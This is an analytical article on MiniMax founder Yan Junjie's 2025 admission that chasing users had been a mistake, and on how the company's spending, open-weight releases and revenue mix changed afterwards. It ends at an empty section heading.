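# Yan Junjie on MiniMax's 2024 strategy: why he put model progress before user growth

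## MiniMax in 2024 and what Yan said had gone wrong

Yan Junjie (闫俊杰) is the founder, chairman and chief executive of MiniMax, a Shanghai company that develops foundation models and sells products based on them. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that serves many tasks and products. In January 2025 Yan argued that Chinese AI companies had wrongly copied the growth methods of the mobile internet by buying users through advertising, in the mistaken belief that more users would make their models better. He said that MiniMax had made mistakes of its own. The company had grown through consumer apps and was known at the time mainly for Talkie, an app for chatting with AI characters.

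Yan was born in 1989 in a small county in Henan province. He studied mathematics and took a doctorate in pattern recognition at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In a 2025 keynote published by MiniMax (2025), he said he was among the first doctoral students in China to focus on deep learning. He joined SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, in 2015 and rose to vice president, leading more than 700 people, according to Tech Buzz China's *YAN Junjie (闫俊杰)* (2026). He left in late 2021 and registered MiniMax that December, about a year before ChatGPT appeared. The newsletter Turing Post reported that Yun Yeyi, also from SenseTime, became his co-founder and that the game studio miHoYo was an early backer. MiniMax listed its shares in Hong Kong on 9 January 2026, and its prospectus gives a much firmer picture of the company in 2024 than the press had at the time.

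### The company at the end of 2024

Most of MiniMax's users came through Talkie, which it offers abroad, and Xingye, the Chinese version. Osawa's *A Booming Competitor to Character.AI Plots Its Next Move*, in The Information, described Talkie as one of the most-downloaded AI apps in the United States, with a core audience of young people. The newer success was Hailuo AI, which took off with video generation in the autumn of 2024. The company also ran a general assistant under its own name and an Open Platform, which charges developers and companies for access to its models by the token, the small unit of text that a model processes.

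The usual measures of an app's size are daily and monthly active users (DAU and MAU), the number of different people who use it in a day or a month. In practice MiniMax counts devices and accounts, so one person can appear twice. Under the definition in MiniMax's *Glossary of Technical Terms*, part of the prospectus, the MAU figure for a year is the average of its monthly figures. MiniMax reported the following for 2024:

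| Product | Average MAU, 2024 | Cumulative users, end of 2024 | Revenue, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye | 14.7 million | 96.1 million | US$19.5 million |
| MiniMax app | 2.2 million | 13.5 million | none |
| Hailuo AI | 2.2 million | 5.7 million | US$2.3 million |
| Open Platform and other enterprise services | 5,000 | 42,000 | US$8.7 million |

(The Hailuo AI average seems to cover only the months since its release. A full-year average of that size would require more active users in the last quarter than the product had ever signed up.)

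Across all consumer products, average MAU rose from 3.1 million in 2023 to 19.1 million in 2024. KrASIA's *Forget the price wars* (2025), an English version of an article from the Chinese outlet 36Kr, reported that Talkie alone had 29.77 million monthly users in December 2024. That is hard to reconcile with the prospectus, in which Talkie and Xingye together averaged 12.4 million over the first nine months of the year and 14.7 million over all twelve, implying about 21.6 million for the last quarter. December could still have reached 29.77 million, but only if October and November averaged about 17.5 million and usage then jumped by 70%. That seems unlikely, since the two apps averaged only 20.1 million in the first nine months of 2025. The press figure probably uses a different counting method, and the prospectus is the better guide.

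MiniMax's revenue in 2024 was US$30.5 million, and nearly half of that, US$14.6 million, came from advertisements in Talkie and Xingye. Subscriptions and purchases in the two apps brought in under US$5 million. Much of MiniMax's income therefore depended on how many people looked at the screen, as it does at a mobile internet company. Several industry sources told 36Kr that MiniMax hoped to repeat Talkie's model with Xingye and Hailuo AI, and had designed both to include elements of companionship and social interaction, according to KrASIA's *Talkie’s global traction puts MiniMax in AI’s top tier, but risks loom*.

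The models behind these apps were closed. Customers could use them through MiniMax's products or pay for access, but nobody outside the company could download them. MiniMax did not release a model with open weights, meaning trained parameters that anyone can download and run, until January 2025, three years after its founding. Yan and most of the industry loosely call this kind of release open source.

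MiniMax invested heavily in its models. In 2023 it put over 80% of its computing resources into a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for any given input, so a large model costs less to run. Turing Post reported that the team failed repeatedly before producing a usable version late that year. In 2024 the company spent US$189.0 million on research and development, six times its revenue.

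### The advertising contest

The idea of a user-data loop drove much of the industry's spending on users. In this loop, more users yield more data, which improves the product and attracts more users. If the loop works, it makes sense to pay for users long before they bring in any money, because a rival who gets them first will also get the better product.

Chinese AI companies spent a lot on advertising. The advertising tracker AppGrowing counted more than 6.25 million advertisements for China's ten leading AI apps from the time Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi chatbot, began to spend heavily. KrASIA reported that these would cost about RMB 1.5 billion (US$210 million) at market rates. This estimate is based on the number of advertisements rather than company accounts, so the companies could have spent less if they received discounts. Some in the industry joked that the main beneficiaries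 of the AI boom were Bilibili, Douyin and Xiaohongshu, the platforms that sold the advertising space.

Companies were paying more to attract users while a price war lowered what they charged developers. In May 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, cut the price of its V2 model to as little as RMB 1 per million tokens, and others, including ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, responded with their own cuts.

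MiniMax was itself buying growth, the habit Yan described. Its selling and distribution expenses were US$87.0 million in 2024, according to results carried by the Malaysian newspaper Kosmo. That was nearly three times its revenue that year and a little under half of its research spending. The category covers more than advertising, and Talkie's market is abroad, so the figure doesn't show how large a part MiniMax played in the contest inside China.

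### What Yan admitted

Yan set out his criticism in a January 2025 interview with LatePost (晚点), a Chinese business outlet. That month MiniMax released MiniMax-01, its first models with open weights. His best-known statements reached English readers through two reports that don't name the interviewer. KrASIA credited them to "a recent interview" later that month, while Turing Post, which reported them a year later, didn't say when or where he made them. The timing and subject suggest that they come from the LatePost interview, but neither report confirms this.

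He made four admissions that concern MiniMax:

- He was inexperienced. MiniMax was "my first time starting a business", he said in the version that Turing Post printed, and he lacked a lot of experience.
- He should have opened the models from the beginning. "We would have gone open source on day one" is how KrASIA gave the second half of the sentence, the first half being "if we had to start over". Turing Post also reported him as reflecting that the team had underestimated how much a technical reputation matters.
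- MiniMax wavered between two ways of running an AI company. A growth-driven company expands through advertising and product features, while a technology-driven company expands through better models. By accounts of the LatePost interview, Yan conceded that MiniMax had not properly chosen.
- DAU, the number that app companies watch most closely, is a vanity metric: it looks impressive and reveals little about progress. Turing Post reported the same thought more mildly, with DAU as a weak proxy for intelligence.

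Yan's admissions about inexperience and open source are quoted directly. The other two are available in English mainly as paraphrase, so they are weaker evidence, though the company's records support the one about wavering. MiniMax's *Financial Information*, the financial chapter of its prospectus, states that the company had followed a "product-oriented growth approach" since its founding. It also calls the quality of the company's models the most critical factor in its results. These views are compatible, but in 2024 MiniMax had to divide its money between product growth and model quality.

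Yan's harshest words were about the Chinese AI industry as a whole. In an interview quoted by KrASIA, he said that for the past two years it had laboured under "a massive misconception", namely that a model improves faster when more people use it. He blamed this idea for the enormous sums that companies were spending on traffic.

Yan largely blamed himself for the open-source decision, which was within his power. He said it was wrong and attributed it to his own inexperience. The pronoun is uncertain, since KrASIA's translation has "we" and Turing Post's has "I". Chinese sentences often leave out the subject, so the translators may have chosen it. He was much less direct about buying users. The subject of that sentence is the industry, and it covers MiniMax only as a member. In the quoted remarks, he doesn't mention any campaign he regretted or any sum he wished he had spent on training.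 The sentence is not quite a confession, though a reader who knows about the US$87.0 million can take it as one.

Later retellings have tended to simplify this in Yan's favour. Turing Post wrote that MiniMax had built its entire technical stack around the principle that it was "not optimizing for MAUs". If that were so, Yan would have had little to regret. The same article quotes him as saying that consumer apps generate the diverse, messy data that general intelligence needs, which is close to the user-data loop he rejected. Neither quotation is dated, so they may come from different stages of his thinking, or he may believe that varied data helps but that having more users doesn't in itself. Either way, the claim that MiniMax never cared about user numbers does not fit its accounts for 2024.

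### Whether DeepSeek prompted the rethink

In early 2025 DeepSeek became the standard example of a Chinese company that had put research first, published its weights and won users without much advertising. It would be natural to suppose that Yan changed his mind after watching this happen, and one later report does place his remarks after the release of DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that made the company famous around the world. The dates are against it:

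| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | DeepSeek-V2 and its price cut |
| July 2024 | Yan speaks at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai |
| 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| 15 January 2025 | MiniMax-01 |
| 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 |

MiniMax published its weights five days before R1 came out, so R1 cannot have prompted that decision. R1 probably did not prompt the interview either. The KrASIA article that quotes Yan discusses DeepSeek's V2 and V3 at some length but does not mention R1, which suggests that its author wrote it before R1 had attracted much attention.

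V3 is harder to rule out as an influence on MiniMax's decision to publish its weights. DeepSeek released V3, also with its weights, less than three weeks before MiniMax-01 appeared. That is too little time to train a model with 456 billion parameters and write a 68-page technical paper about it, so the research behind MiniMax-01 must have started well before V3 came out. But MiniMax could have decided to publish the weights late, and DeepSeek had already published the weights of earlier models. DeepSeek's example may therefore have influenced Yan, but R1 can't have been what changed his mind.

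Yan's remarks in July 2024 also suggest that his view changed gradually. At the Shanghai conference, Sun (2024) reported, Yan called lowering the error rate of large models the most critical issue and hoped to bring it down to single digits within six months to a year. He planned to do this through better training efficiency, new network structures and improved alignment (getting a model to do what people intend). This was already the technology-driven view, but when he discussed the price war, he still treated user growth as a business advantage. He said lower prices would bring more users who stayed longer, and the extra traffic and value would help companies find better business models. He did not say that the traffic would improve the models, so he had no need to retract the remark six months later, though by then he described the pursuit of traffic as a mistake.

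### The account he gave Luo Yonghao

In December 2025, a few weeks before the listing, Yan gave a long interview to Luo Yonghao, a Chinese entrepreneur and talk-show host. In the part that Turing Post quoted, Yan recalled working on speech recognition as an intern at Baidu in 2014. The team there found that accuracy rose smoothly and predictably as they added data and computing power. Researchers now call this pattern a scaling law, and it underlies the approach of training ever larger models. "It happened at a Chinese company," Yan told Luo, but "we didn't capitalize on it."

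Both accounts describe a failure to follow the technology, but by different people. In the January 2025 interview, "we" means MiniMax, and Yan could have avoided the mistake. In the December passage, "we" is closer to the Chinese AI industry as a whole, and the chance was missed years before MiniMax existed, when Yan was a student with no power to act on it. The December story makes a better founding legend for a company about to sell shares, but the January interview is better evidence of what went wrong in 2024, because Yan gave it within weeks of the year's end and some of what he said reflected badly on him.

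## Why more users do not make a better model, according to Yan

Yan's criticism rests on two claims, that more users do not make a model better and that a better model brings more users. The first is harder to accept because it contradicts an assumption that had worked well for internet companies, and he explained it less than the second. KrASIA printed his remark about the industry's "massive misconception" but not his reasons. Turing Post, paraphrasing Yan without citing a source, adds that he thinks too many users can even slow work on the models.

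Mars Xue, a vice president of MiniMax, went further than Yan at the 2026 Shanghai Forum, a conference at Fudan University. Xue (2026) compared the "flywheel" of the internet industry with that of foundation models, and said that for foundation models "traffic is no longer that relevant". Like Yan, he didn't explain why user data would matter less. Following a single piece of user data through both kinds of system helps show why it might.

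### The loop in a recommendation app

A short-video app has to decide which video to show next. The user-data loop works like this:

1. The app shows a video, and the user clicks on it or scrolls past.
2. The app records the choice as a label, an answer that the system can learn from.
3. Training on many such labels makes the system better at predicting what people will click on.
4. Better recommendations keep people in the app and attract others, who make more choices.

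Xue described the last two steps. The loop gets its power from the label, which costs nothing, arrives within seconds and measures almost exactly what the app is trying to increase. Nobody has to judge whether the user was right to click. (People do click on things they then regret, but the app can correct for much of this by counting how long they watch.)

### Where the chain breaks

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant to find the mistake in a long calculation. The model answers, the user writes "thanks" and the conversation ends. The company now has a record of the exchange, but it doesn't know whether the answer was right, because the user may have been happy with a wrong one. This problem is worst for hard questions, since people tend to ask about things they can't work out themselves. The company therefore has plenty of data but very few labels showing which answers were right.

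Even good labels from users would account for only a small part of a model's ability, which comes mostly from its architecture, computing power, selected data and post-training. Post-training follows the first large training run and teaches the model to carry out tasks. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward.

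In December 2026, Yan said Chinese models had not improved faster mainly because the base models were too small and reinforcement learning could be better. He didn't mention a shortage of users. According to 东方财富网's *闫俊杰谈MiniMax上市后表现* (2026), a repost of an article from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, MiniMax had just released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters. The company held it back for two months after the first training run to work on reinforcement learning. That work used 20% as much computing power as the first run and trained separate expert models for 28 fields before combining them. Yan plans to raise the share to 50% for the next version.

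Olive Song, a MiniMax researcher, gave a smaller example in The Cognitive Revolution's *Intelligence with Everyone*, a podcast episode that combines one of her talks with an interview. During experiments for the M1 model, accuracy stopped rising when in theory it should have kept rising. The team found the cause by checking the network layer by layer, and more users would not have helped them find it. Part of the model had to calculate with greater numerical precision.

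Companion apps such as Talkie are an important exception to this argument. If the company wants longer chats, a user's continued chatting is a signal much like a click. The user-data loop may work quite well there, though it could make the characters more engaging without making the model any better at mathematics or programming. MiniMax's largest product in 2024 was a companion app, which makes the belief that Yan later attacked easier to understand.

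Only parts of this argument come from Yan himself:

| Step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| User data improves an internet app, which then attracts more users | Xue |
| A click is a cheap and direct label | Reconstruction |
| A casual chat rarely shows whether a hard answer was right | Reconstruction |
| Ability comes mainly from the model's design and training | Xue in general terms; Yan on model size and reinforcement learning |
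| More users therefore do not mean faster improvement | Yan |

### A million clicks and a million chat turns

Suppose a video app shows each of 10,000 videos 100 times, so that users make a million choices to click or scroll past, each of which is a label for the system. If a video's true click rate is 10%, then 100 showings are enough to estimate it with a standard error (the typical size of a miss) of 3 percentage points. With ten times as many users, the system becomes more accurate, and the error falls to just under 1 point.

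Now take a million turns of chat with an assistant. Assume that 5% contain a question hard enough to teach the model something, that users react clearly to 2% of those answers, and that their verdict is correct four times out of five. That gives:

- 50,000 hard questions
- 1,000 reactions
- 800 correct labels, mixed with 200 wrong ones.

Ten times as many users would produce 8,000 correct labels and 2,000 wrong ones. If the wrong ones are random, the model can still learn from the majority. But if users tend to approve of answers that sound confident, more users will mainly teach the model to sound confident. A thumbs-down also doesn't show the model what the right answer is.

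The percentages could be far off and the gap would still be large. If users reacted to 20% of the hard answers, a million turns would still produce only 10,000 labels, 1% of what the video app gets.

A developer can do better without users by having the model try 1,000 programming problems 1,000 times each and using automatic tests to mark the million attempts. (These are less varied than a million different problems, so the comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage.) The main expense is the computing power needed to run the model, and reducing it is part of Yan's strategy. He told the investment podcast *Invest in Progress* that lower running costs let MiniMax do more reinforcement learning and produce more synthetic training data with the same resources, as reported in 字母榜's *闫俊杰最新访谈* (2026). He expects post-training to become increasingly important, and said that MiniMax might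 one day have the largest post-training system of any company.

### The loop that MiniMax puts in its place

Xue described a different loop in Shanghai. Researchers and engineers are more productive when they use the current model, so they build a more capable one sooner, and that model helps them more in the next round. Users come in later, as the market for whatever the new model can do.

Xue tied this to MiniMax's five-level scale. At the third level, a model is an agent that plans a task and delivers a finished result. At the fourth, it can innovate, and he expects it to start by contributing ideas for developing the next model. He said that all the leading labs, including MiniMax, already rely heavily on models to develop new ones, and that in coding this loop had begun to accelerate itself by the end of 2025.

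He gave no measurements of how much faster MiniMax works as a result. Song's examples are more modest. An internal agent at MiniMax follows new papers and blog posts, sorts them by subject and summarises them for researchers, who also use coding agents to learn unfamiliar software. In these examples, the agents save time on reading and programming but don't come up with research ideas of their own. The loop can start without such ideas because much of the work of building a model is engineering.

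If the loop is as strong as Xue suggested, it may not favour MiniMax. The companies with the best models would also have the best research assistants, and Yan accepts that American models are still ahead. In December 2025 he told his interviewer, the investment manager Lawrence Burns, that the best Chinese models had about 95% of the performance of the leading American ones. According to 字母榜, he said in the later podcast that the remaining 5% might be harder to close than everything before it. Xue was more optimistic and said that the gap was narrowing quickly.

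Users can also improve a model indirectly, because their payments help a company buy more computing power, even if it never learns anything from their conversations. This is probably the best argument for chasing growth, but it depends on users bringing in more than they cost. MiniMax's users did not do so in 2024, when the company spent heavily on selling and distribution. Users also take up computing power whenever they use a product, and Yan told Burns that computing power is always a constraint for a Chinese AI company. That may be what he meant by scale slowing down work on the models, though Turing Post doesn't give his reasoning.

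### Kind of use and number of users

Yan has said that consumer apps supply data "necessary to train truly general intelligence". In the quotation that Turing Post prints, his next sentence compares consumer apps with business customers, whose needs, he says, push models towards "narrow, predictable tasks". So his point is about the kind of use, which is compatible with thinking that the number of users matters little. Developers can learn more from a thousand people who use a model for a thousand different purposes than from a million who all use it for companionship.

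The two statements are consistent, but "necessary" seems too strong. MiniMax had plenty of consumer data. Turing Post reports that Talkie handles more than 90 million conversations a day and that this engagement feeds back into the models, but doesn't explain how. Yet MiniMax turned to other sources to build a strong coding model. Song said that M2, a model for coding and office work, was trained using real data from the internet and many software environments in which it could pursue goals that a program can check. Expert developers on MiniMax's staff also helped define the problems, graded the model's behaviour and finished work, and pointed out habits that other developers wouldn't trust, including unsafe use of the command line.

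Human judgement does improve models. MiniMax's prospectus describes reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to train it, as a standard way to make models follow instructions and respond better. OpenAI used the method to turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. The method doesn't require a mass audience, because a company can pay people to compare answers carefully.

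Song's account of what happens after a release is the best evidence that ordinary use matters too. In the interview carried by The Cognitive Revolution, she said that testing by MiniMax's own developers is "not enough". Once a model is out, the team collects problems from outside developers and users, separates the fundamental ones from simple oversights, and assigns them to researchers who try to fix them in the next version. At the time, MiniMax was releasing a version every one to one and a half months. People do the learning in this process, by reading the complaints and deciding what to change.

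The first users help find faults much more than later ones do. If a fault appears once in 10,000 sessions, a test of 1,000 sessions has about a 10% chance of showing it even once. In 100,000 sessions it should appear about ten times, which is enough for someone to notice and investigate. Ten million sessions would show the same fault about 1,000 times. A larger audience will still reveal rarer problems, but each new million users adds less than the one before.

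MiniMax built its first app, Glow, to see how its early models performed. The app let people chat with virtual companions, and millions signed up, far more than the team needed for the test.

Coding agents, which write, run and correct programs over many steps, come closest to bringing the old loop back. Test results and developers' decisions to keep or discard a change are much more like clicks than a "thanks" at the end of a chat is, and a company that runs a popular coding tool could in principle collect millions of them. Song's account describes reinforcement learning on coding tasks and feedback from developers, but does not mention training on customers' sessions. It is therefore better evidence that models learn from coding work than that they learn from having many coding customers.

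Yan's claim therefore holds up if it means only that the number of users is a poor target for a company that wants a better model. The stronger claim that a model learns nothing from use conflicts with MiniMax's own practice. Yan doesn't appear to have made that claim, since he was disputing the belief that more users mean faster improvement.

Releasing open weights is a good test of whether MiniMax acts on this view, because it cuts the company off from much of its user data. As Song noted, people who run a model on their own machines can keep their data there, and fewer of them will pay to use MiniMax's service. In return, the company sees what others can do with the model. Yan told Burns that developers had based about 300 open models on H3, a MiniMax video model, within two weeks of its release, according to 字母榜. One of them, from the American company fal.ai, makes five seconds of video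 in three seconds. Developers have used that speed to run live streams that change at viewers' request, and Yan said such experiments help MiniMax learn what its models can do and what they still lack.

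## What changed in MiniMax's spending, releases and staff

In the LatePost interview, Yan said that growth-driven and technology-driven management can each work, but not together in one company. Suppose a company can run only one large computing job this quarter. A product manager with a target for daily users wants to use it for a feature that keeps people in the app, while a researcher wants to use it for a training run that may fail. Both requests are reasonable, so a company that hasn't decided which goal comes first will have the same argument next quarter.

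Yan chose technology and accepted weaker short-term numbers, the departure of some middle managers, and doubt from outsiders. The spending and the model releases are on public record, but the evidence for the departures is Yan's own account.

### Marketing and research

The prospectus and MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) give these figures, in millions of US dollars:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
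|---|---|---|---|
| Selling and distribution | 22.8 | 87.0 | 51.9 |
| Research and development | 70.0 | 189.0 | 252.8 |
| Selling expenses per dollar of research | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

In 2025 MiniMax's selling expenses fell by 40% and its research spending rose by 33.8%, so it spent about 55% less on selling per dollar of research than in 2024 (0.60 / 1.338 = 0.45). Selling expenses are a good measure of the habit Yan criticised, because 97.5% of them in 2024 went to "business promotion", which covers brand campaigns, marketing and efforts to add users.

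The cut saved US$35.1 million, a little over half of the US$63.8 million increase in research spending. Nearly all the extra research money went to computing power. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax spent US$39.3 million more on cloud services for training than a year earlier, while research staff pay stayed at US$28.5 million.

Research spending had grown much faster in 2024, by 170%. MiniMax was already spending heavily on its models when Yan gave the interview. In 2025 it also stopped raising its marketing budget.

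To see when the cut began, it helps to break the years into shorter periods. The figures below also draw on MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). Some come from subtracting one published total from another, and all are quarterly averages in millions of US dollars:

| Period | Selling | Research | Selling per dollar of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2024 | 17.8 | 46.2 | 0.38 |
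| October to December 2024 | 33.6 | 50.3 | 0.67 |
| January to June 2025 | 16.4 | 62.2 | 0.26 |
| July to September 2025 | 6.5 | 56.0 | 0.12 |
| October to December 2025 | 12.6 | 72.5 | 0.17 |
| January to June 2026 | 13.5 | 148.4 | 0.09 |

MiniMax had not yet cut its selling expenses by the January 2025 interview. In the last quarter of 2024, it spent almost twice as much on selling as in an average quarter earlier that year, possibly to promote the new Hailuo AI. Yan may have decided on the cut by December, while MiniMax still had campaigns to pay for, but there is no sign of this in the accounts.

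That expensive quarter also makes the 40% fall look steeper. In the first half of 2025, MiniMax spent only slightly less per quarter than in the first nine months of 2024. Spending fell sharply only in the third quarter of 2025, then partly recovered.

MiniMax attributed the lower spending to an "organic" approach, which relies on good products and word of mouth to bring in users. But the company was also preparing to go public and had spent US$2.9 million on the listing by June 2025. Lower marketing spending makes a loss-making company look better to investors. Yan's change of mind and the listing would both have pushed spending down, and the accounts don't show how much each contributed.

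The listing raised about HK$4.8 billion (roughly US$615 million) before costs, according to Maples Group (2026), a law firm that advised MiniMax. Yicai Global reported in *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* that the company planned to spend about 90% of the proceeds on research and development over five years and about 10% on working capital. The research and development share covers consumer products as well as models, so not all of it is for training.

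### Staff

Company accounts don't show which managers left or why. The research payroll was flat in 2025, which could mean that people left, or that nobody left and MiniMax hired few people.

In June 2025 MiniMax appointed two heads of model research as executive directors. Zhao Pengyu leads work on language models, and Zhou Yucong leads work on visual models. Yan is also chief technology officer, so three of the four executive directors now run technical work. The fourth, Yun Yeyi, is responsible for products and sales. The appointments fit a technology-driven company, but MiniMax was also applying to list under rules for specialist technology companies, which gave it another reason to put researchers on the board.

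Staff were also familiar with the new priority by July 2025. *大模型“上海队”进入丰产阶段* (2025), a People's Daily article on Shanghai's AI developers, reports that several employees spoke of "doing the model itself well". Yan repeatedly told the newspaper that good models come from technology and that models drive products. A shared slogan is weaker evidence of the change than a budget would be.

MiniMax remained small, with 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025. It then grew quickly, to 568 by June 2026.

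### Open weights and faster releases

MiniMax's clearest break with the past came in January 2025, when it released MiniMax-01 with open weights. The company said it published the weights to encourage research on models that handle long inputs, and to push itself to innovate and keep up its quality (MiniMax, 2025).

Yan said in the LatePost interview that he regretted not having done this sooner. The reasons he gave there had more to do with MiniMax's position in the market. He wanted a technical reputation and the trust that comes with it. He also compared the choice to the one between Apple, which keeps its phone software to itself, and Android, which other manufacturers can use. The comparison suits a company that is behind, because a challenger with few customers gains more from having others build on its work. Apple can stay closed because customers already want its phones.

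Open weights help a developer's reputation because outsiders can check its claims. This mattered for MiniMax-01, which had an unusual design. In a standard model, a mechanism called attention compares each token with the others, so doubling the input's length roughly quadruples this work. MiniMax replaced standard attention in seven of every eight layers with "lightning attention", for which the work only doubles. The company said the model could handle 4 million tokens at once, 20 to 32 times as many as other leading models, and researchers could use the published weights to test that.

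The main language models since then are:

| Model | Release | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01 | January 2025 | Very long inputs |
| M1 | June 2025 | Step-by-step reasoning |
| M2 | Late 2025 | Coding, using software tools and searching for information |
| M2.1 | Late 2025 | Complex instructions in coding and office work |
| M2.5 | February 2026 | The same kinds of work, at lower cost |
| M3 | First half of 2026 | Coding, agents and professional work |

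MiniMax released M1 five months after MiniMax-01. The three versions from M2 to M2.5 came out within 108 days, according to Futu's *MINIMAX Full-Year 2025 Earnings Live Broadcast* (2026), a transcript of the company's results call. Yan said on the call that MiniMax had focused only on training efficiency the year before and now aimed for faster research and shorter gaps between versions.

By late 2026 he also had commercial reasons for openness. He told Burns in the podcast interview that open models suit companies and governments that want control of their data, and that outside developers can try ideas MiniMax has no time for. "We intend to keep open-sourcing until AGI is achieved," he said, as 字母榜 reported in Chinese, but he didn't say what would happen to the weights after that. Yan's test for AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is whether AI can develop new scientific theories.

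Yan has occasionally talked about risk while arguing for faster progress. He once said that successful models scare their makers. In the July 2025 keynote published by MiniMax, he said that AI was improving rapidly with no ceiling in sight. The danger he discussed there was monopoly, which he thought unlikely, partly because open models were catching up. He told Burns that AGI was too important to belong to one company, country or organisation. He did not describe in these remarks how MiniMax tests or restricts its own models.

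### The consumer apps stayed

MiniMax kept its consumer business, which earned 67.2% of revenue in 2025, compared with 71.4% in 2024. It also built a version of M2, called M2-her, for the characters in Talkie and Xingye. Yan's claim that the two approaches can't coexist makes more sense if it is about which goal takes priority when they conflict, since taken literally it is contradicted by MiniMax, which went on running apps for tens of millions of people.

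MiniMax came to rely less on advertising. Advertisements in Talkie and Xingye brought in 47.8% of its revenue in 2024 but only 20.9% in the first nine months of 2025. Over the same periods, the share from Hailuo AI, which earns from subscriptions and purchases, rose from 7.7% to 32.6%. People pay for Hailuo because of the videos its model can make, so its income depends more directly on the quality of the model.

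Yan has since described MiniMax as more selective than it was. On the results call, he said the company had decided in 2023 not to build a general assistant for phones because it had nothing unique to offer there, according to Wallstreetcn's *MiniMax conference call* (2026). This seems to conflict with the prospectus, which shows that the MiniMax app, the company's general assistant, gained 12.9 million new users in 2024. Yan may have meant that MiniMax chose not to put its full effort into competing.

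### From model company to infrastructure company

In its December 2025 prospectus, MiniMax called itself a foundation model company. On the results call of 2 March 2026, Yan said it would become a "platform company". He said internet platforms were gateways for traffic, whereas an AI platform would define new kinds of intelligence and profit from the products built on them. In Wallstreetcn's *When the model begins to grow into a platform* (2026), MiniMax executive Eric Wu said that large Chinese companies might care most about daily active users, while MiniMax cared more about whether it could define a new generation of intelligence.

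The annual report put the idea into a formula:

Value of an AI platform company = intelligence density × token throughput

Token throughput is the number of tokens the company's models process in a given time. MiniMax gave no unit for intelligence density, so nobody can calculate the result. But the formula implies that the company's value doubles if customers use the same model twice as much. MiniMax was again using a measure of volume to describe its own value, 14 months after Yan dismissed DAU.

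Token use is a better measure than daily users in one respect, because it reflects how much work people give the model. Someone who briefly opens an app counts as a daily user but uses hardly any tokens, while an agent that writes software all night uses millions. But a company can raise its token count without improving its model, for example by cutting prices.

In August 2026 MiniMax wrote that a model must first be good enough to complete difficult tasks reliably, and that efficiency then determines how widely people can use it. When Yan recorded the podcast with Burns, he was spending most of his time on the next model, M3 Pro. He also said that MiniMax would keep building its own infrastructure even if this delayed products in the short term, the kind of trade-off he had described in January 2025.

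He changed his description of MiniMax again on 6 December 2026, telling partners at an event in Shanghai that it was now also an "AI-native infrastructure company" with its own computing clusters, storage and sandboxes (closed environments where agents can safely run software). Securities Times' *闫俊杰：MiniMax已成为追求智能前沿的AI原生基建公司* (2026) reported that he said extreme efficiency was necessary to keep advancing the frontier of intelligence, and that M4 had scored only 50 points in MiniMax's internal evaluation. He expected to release stronger versions.

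MiniMax's spending gives some support to the new description. The value of its property and equipment rose from US$1.6 million at the end of 2025 to US$74.9 million six months later. That is still much less than the US$296.9 million it spent on research in those six months, much of it on rented computing power.

MiniMax's spending has shifted further toward research since 2024. In the first half of 2026, the company spent US$11 on research for every dollar on selling, up from about US$2 in 2024. Selling expenses were 17.9% lower than in the first half of 2025, but 42% higher than in the second half.

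However, a company can also buy growth by charging too little, which reduces its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service) and doesn't show up in selling expenses. MiniMax's gross margin fell from about 34% in the second half of 2025 to 17.9% in the first half of 2026. It should have risen, because the Open Platform, which had been much more profitable than the apps, had grown to 63.4% of revenue. If both businesses had kept their margins from the first nine months of 2025, the overall margin would have been about 46%.

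The platform's margin therefore probably fell sharply. Computing power may have become more expensive, or MiniMax may have kept prices low to attract developers. If low prices were the main cause, the company was again spending money to grow, this time on computing.

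## Whether better models brought MiniMax more users and revenue

Yan's other claim, that better models bring users, assumes both that progress in AI creates new demand and that the company with the better model gets it. The first can be true without the second, because customers may choose a cheaper rival or an app already on their phones.

### The error-rate threshold

In July 2024, Yan set a goal of a single-digit error rate because he thought Chinese models had to reach that level to be of real help with people's tasks. He said they had error rates of around 60 to 70%, compared with 30 to 40% for OpenAI's GPT-4. He named no test, so these percentages are best read as rough estimates. According to TMTPost's *"Killer AI Apps" Expected in Three Years, Says Founder of MiniMax* (2024), he also said that high error rates reduce user engagement.

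A task with several steps shows why the last part of the improvement might matter most. Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must go right, and the chance of a mistake is the same at each step whatever happened before:

| Error rate per step | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.003% |
| 30% | 3% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 3% | 74% |

Cutting the error rate from 65% to 30% is a major advance for researchers, but a user would still see the task fail 97 times out of 100. The model would complete half of its tasks only when the error rate fell to about 7%.

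This is an illustration, not a calculation from Yan's figures, which seem to describe whole questions. Real mistakes also aren't independent. A model that misunderstands the request at the start will probably get everything after it wrong, while one that checks its work can recover from a mistake.

The threshold also depends on what people use the model for. People chatting with a character on Talkie aren't looking for a correct answer, so the app could attract millions of users with a model that was useless for long tasks.

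Yan told TMTPost that MiniMax wanted to reach more users while strengthening its technology, and that technical excellence alone was not enough. He also thought a mass-market AI app on the scale of WeChat or TikTok was at least three years away.

### New markets

Xue made a broader version of the argument at the Shanghai Forum. He said models reach a new level every three to six months, and that each jump creates a new market by making new tasks possible.

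Coding was one of his examples. A year earlier, he said, people estimated the market from the number of programmers in the world (30 million), a guess at the share a model could replace, and their salaries. That estimate stopped making sense once models became good enough for people who had never learned to program. He described a similar change in image generation. People judged these models by resolution and beauty until Google's Nano Banana could interpret the text inside a picture and ordinary office workers began making slides with it.

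If thresholds matter, growth should come in jumps. On the March 2026 results call, Yan compared the industry's growth to a staircase, according to Futu's transcript.

Xue's examples support the idea that better models create demand. But they are about the whole industry, and his image example is a Google model. They don't show that MiniMax's own improvements brought it customers.

### Use and revenue

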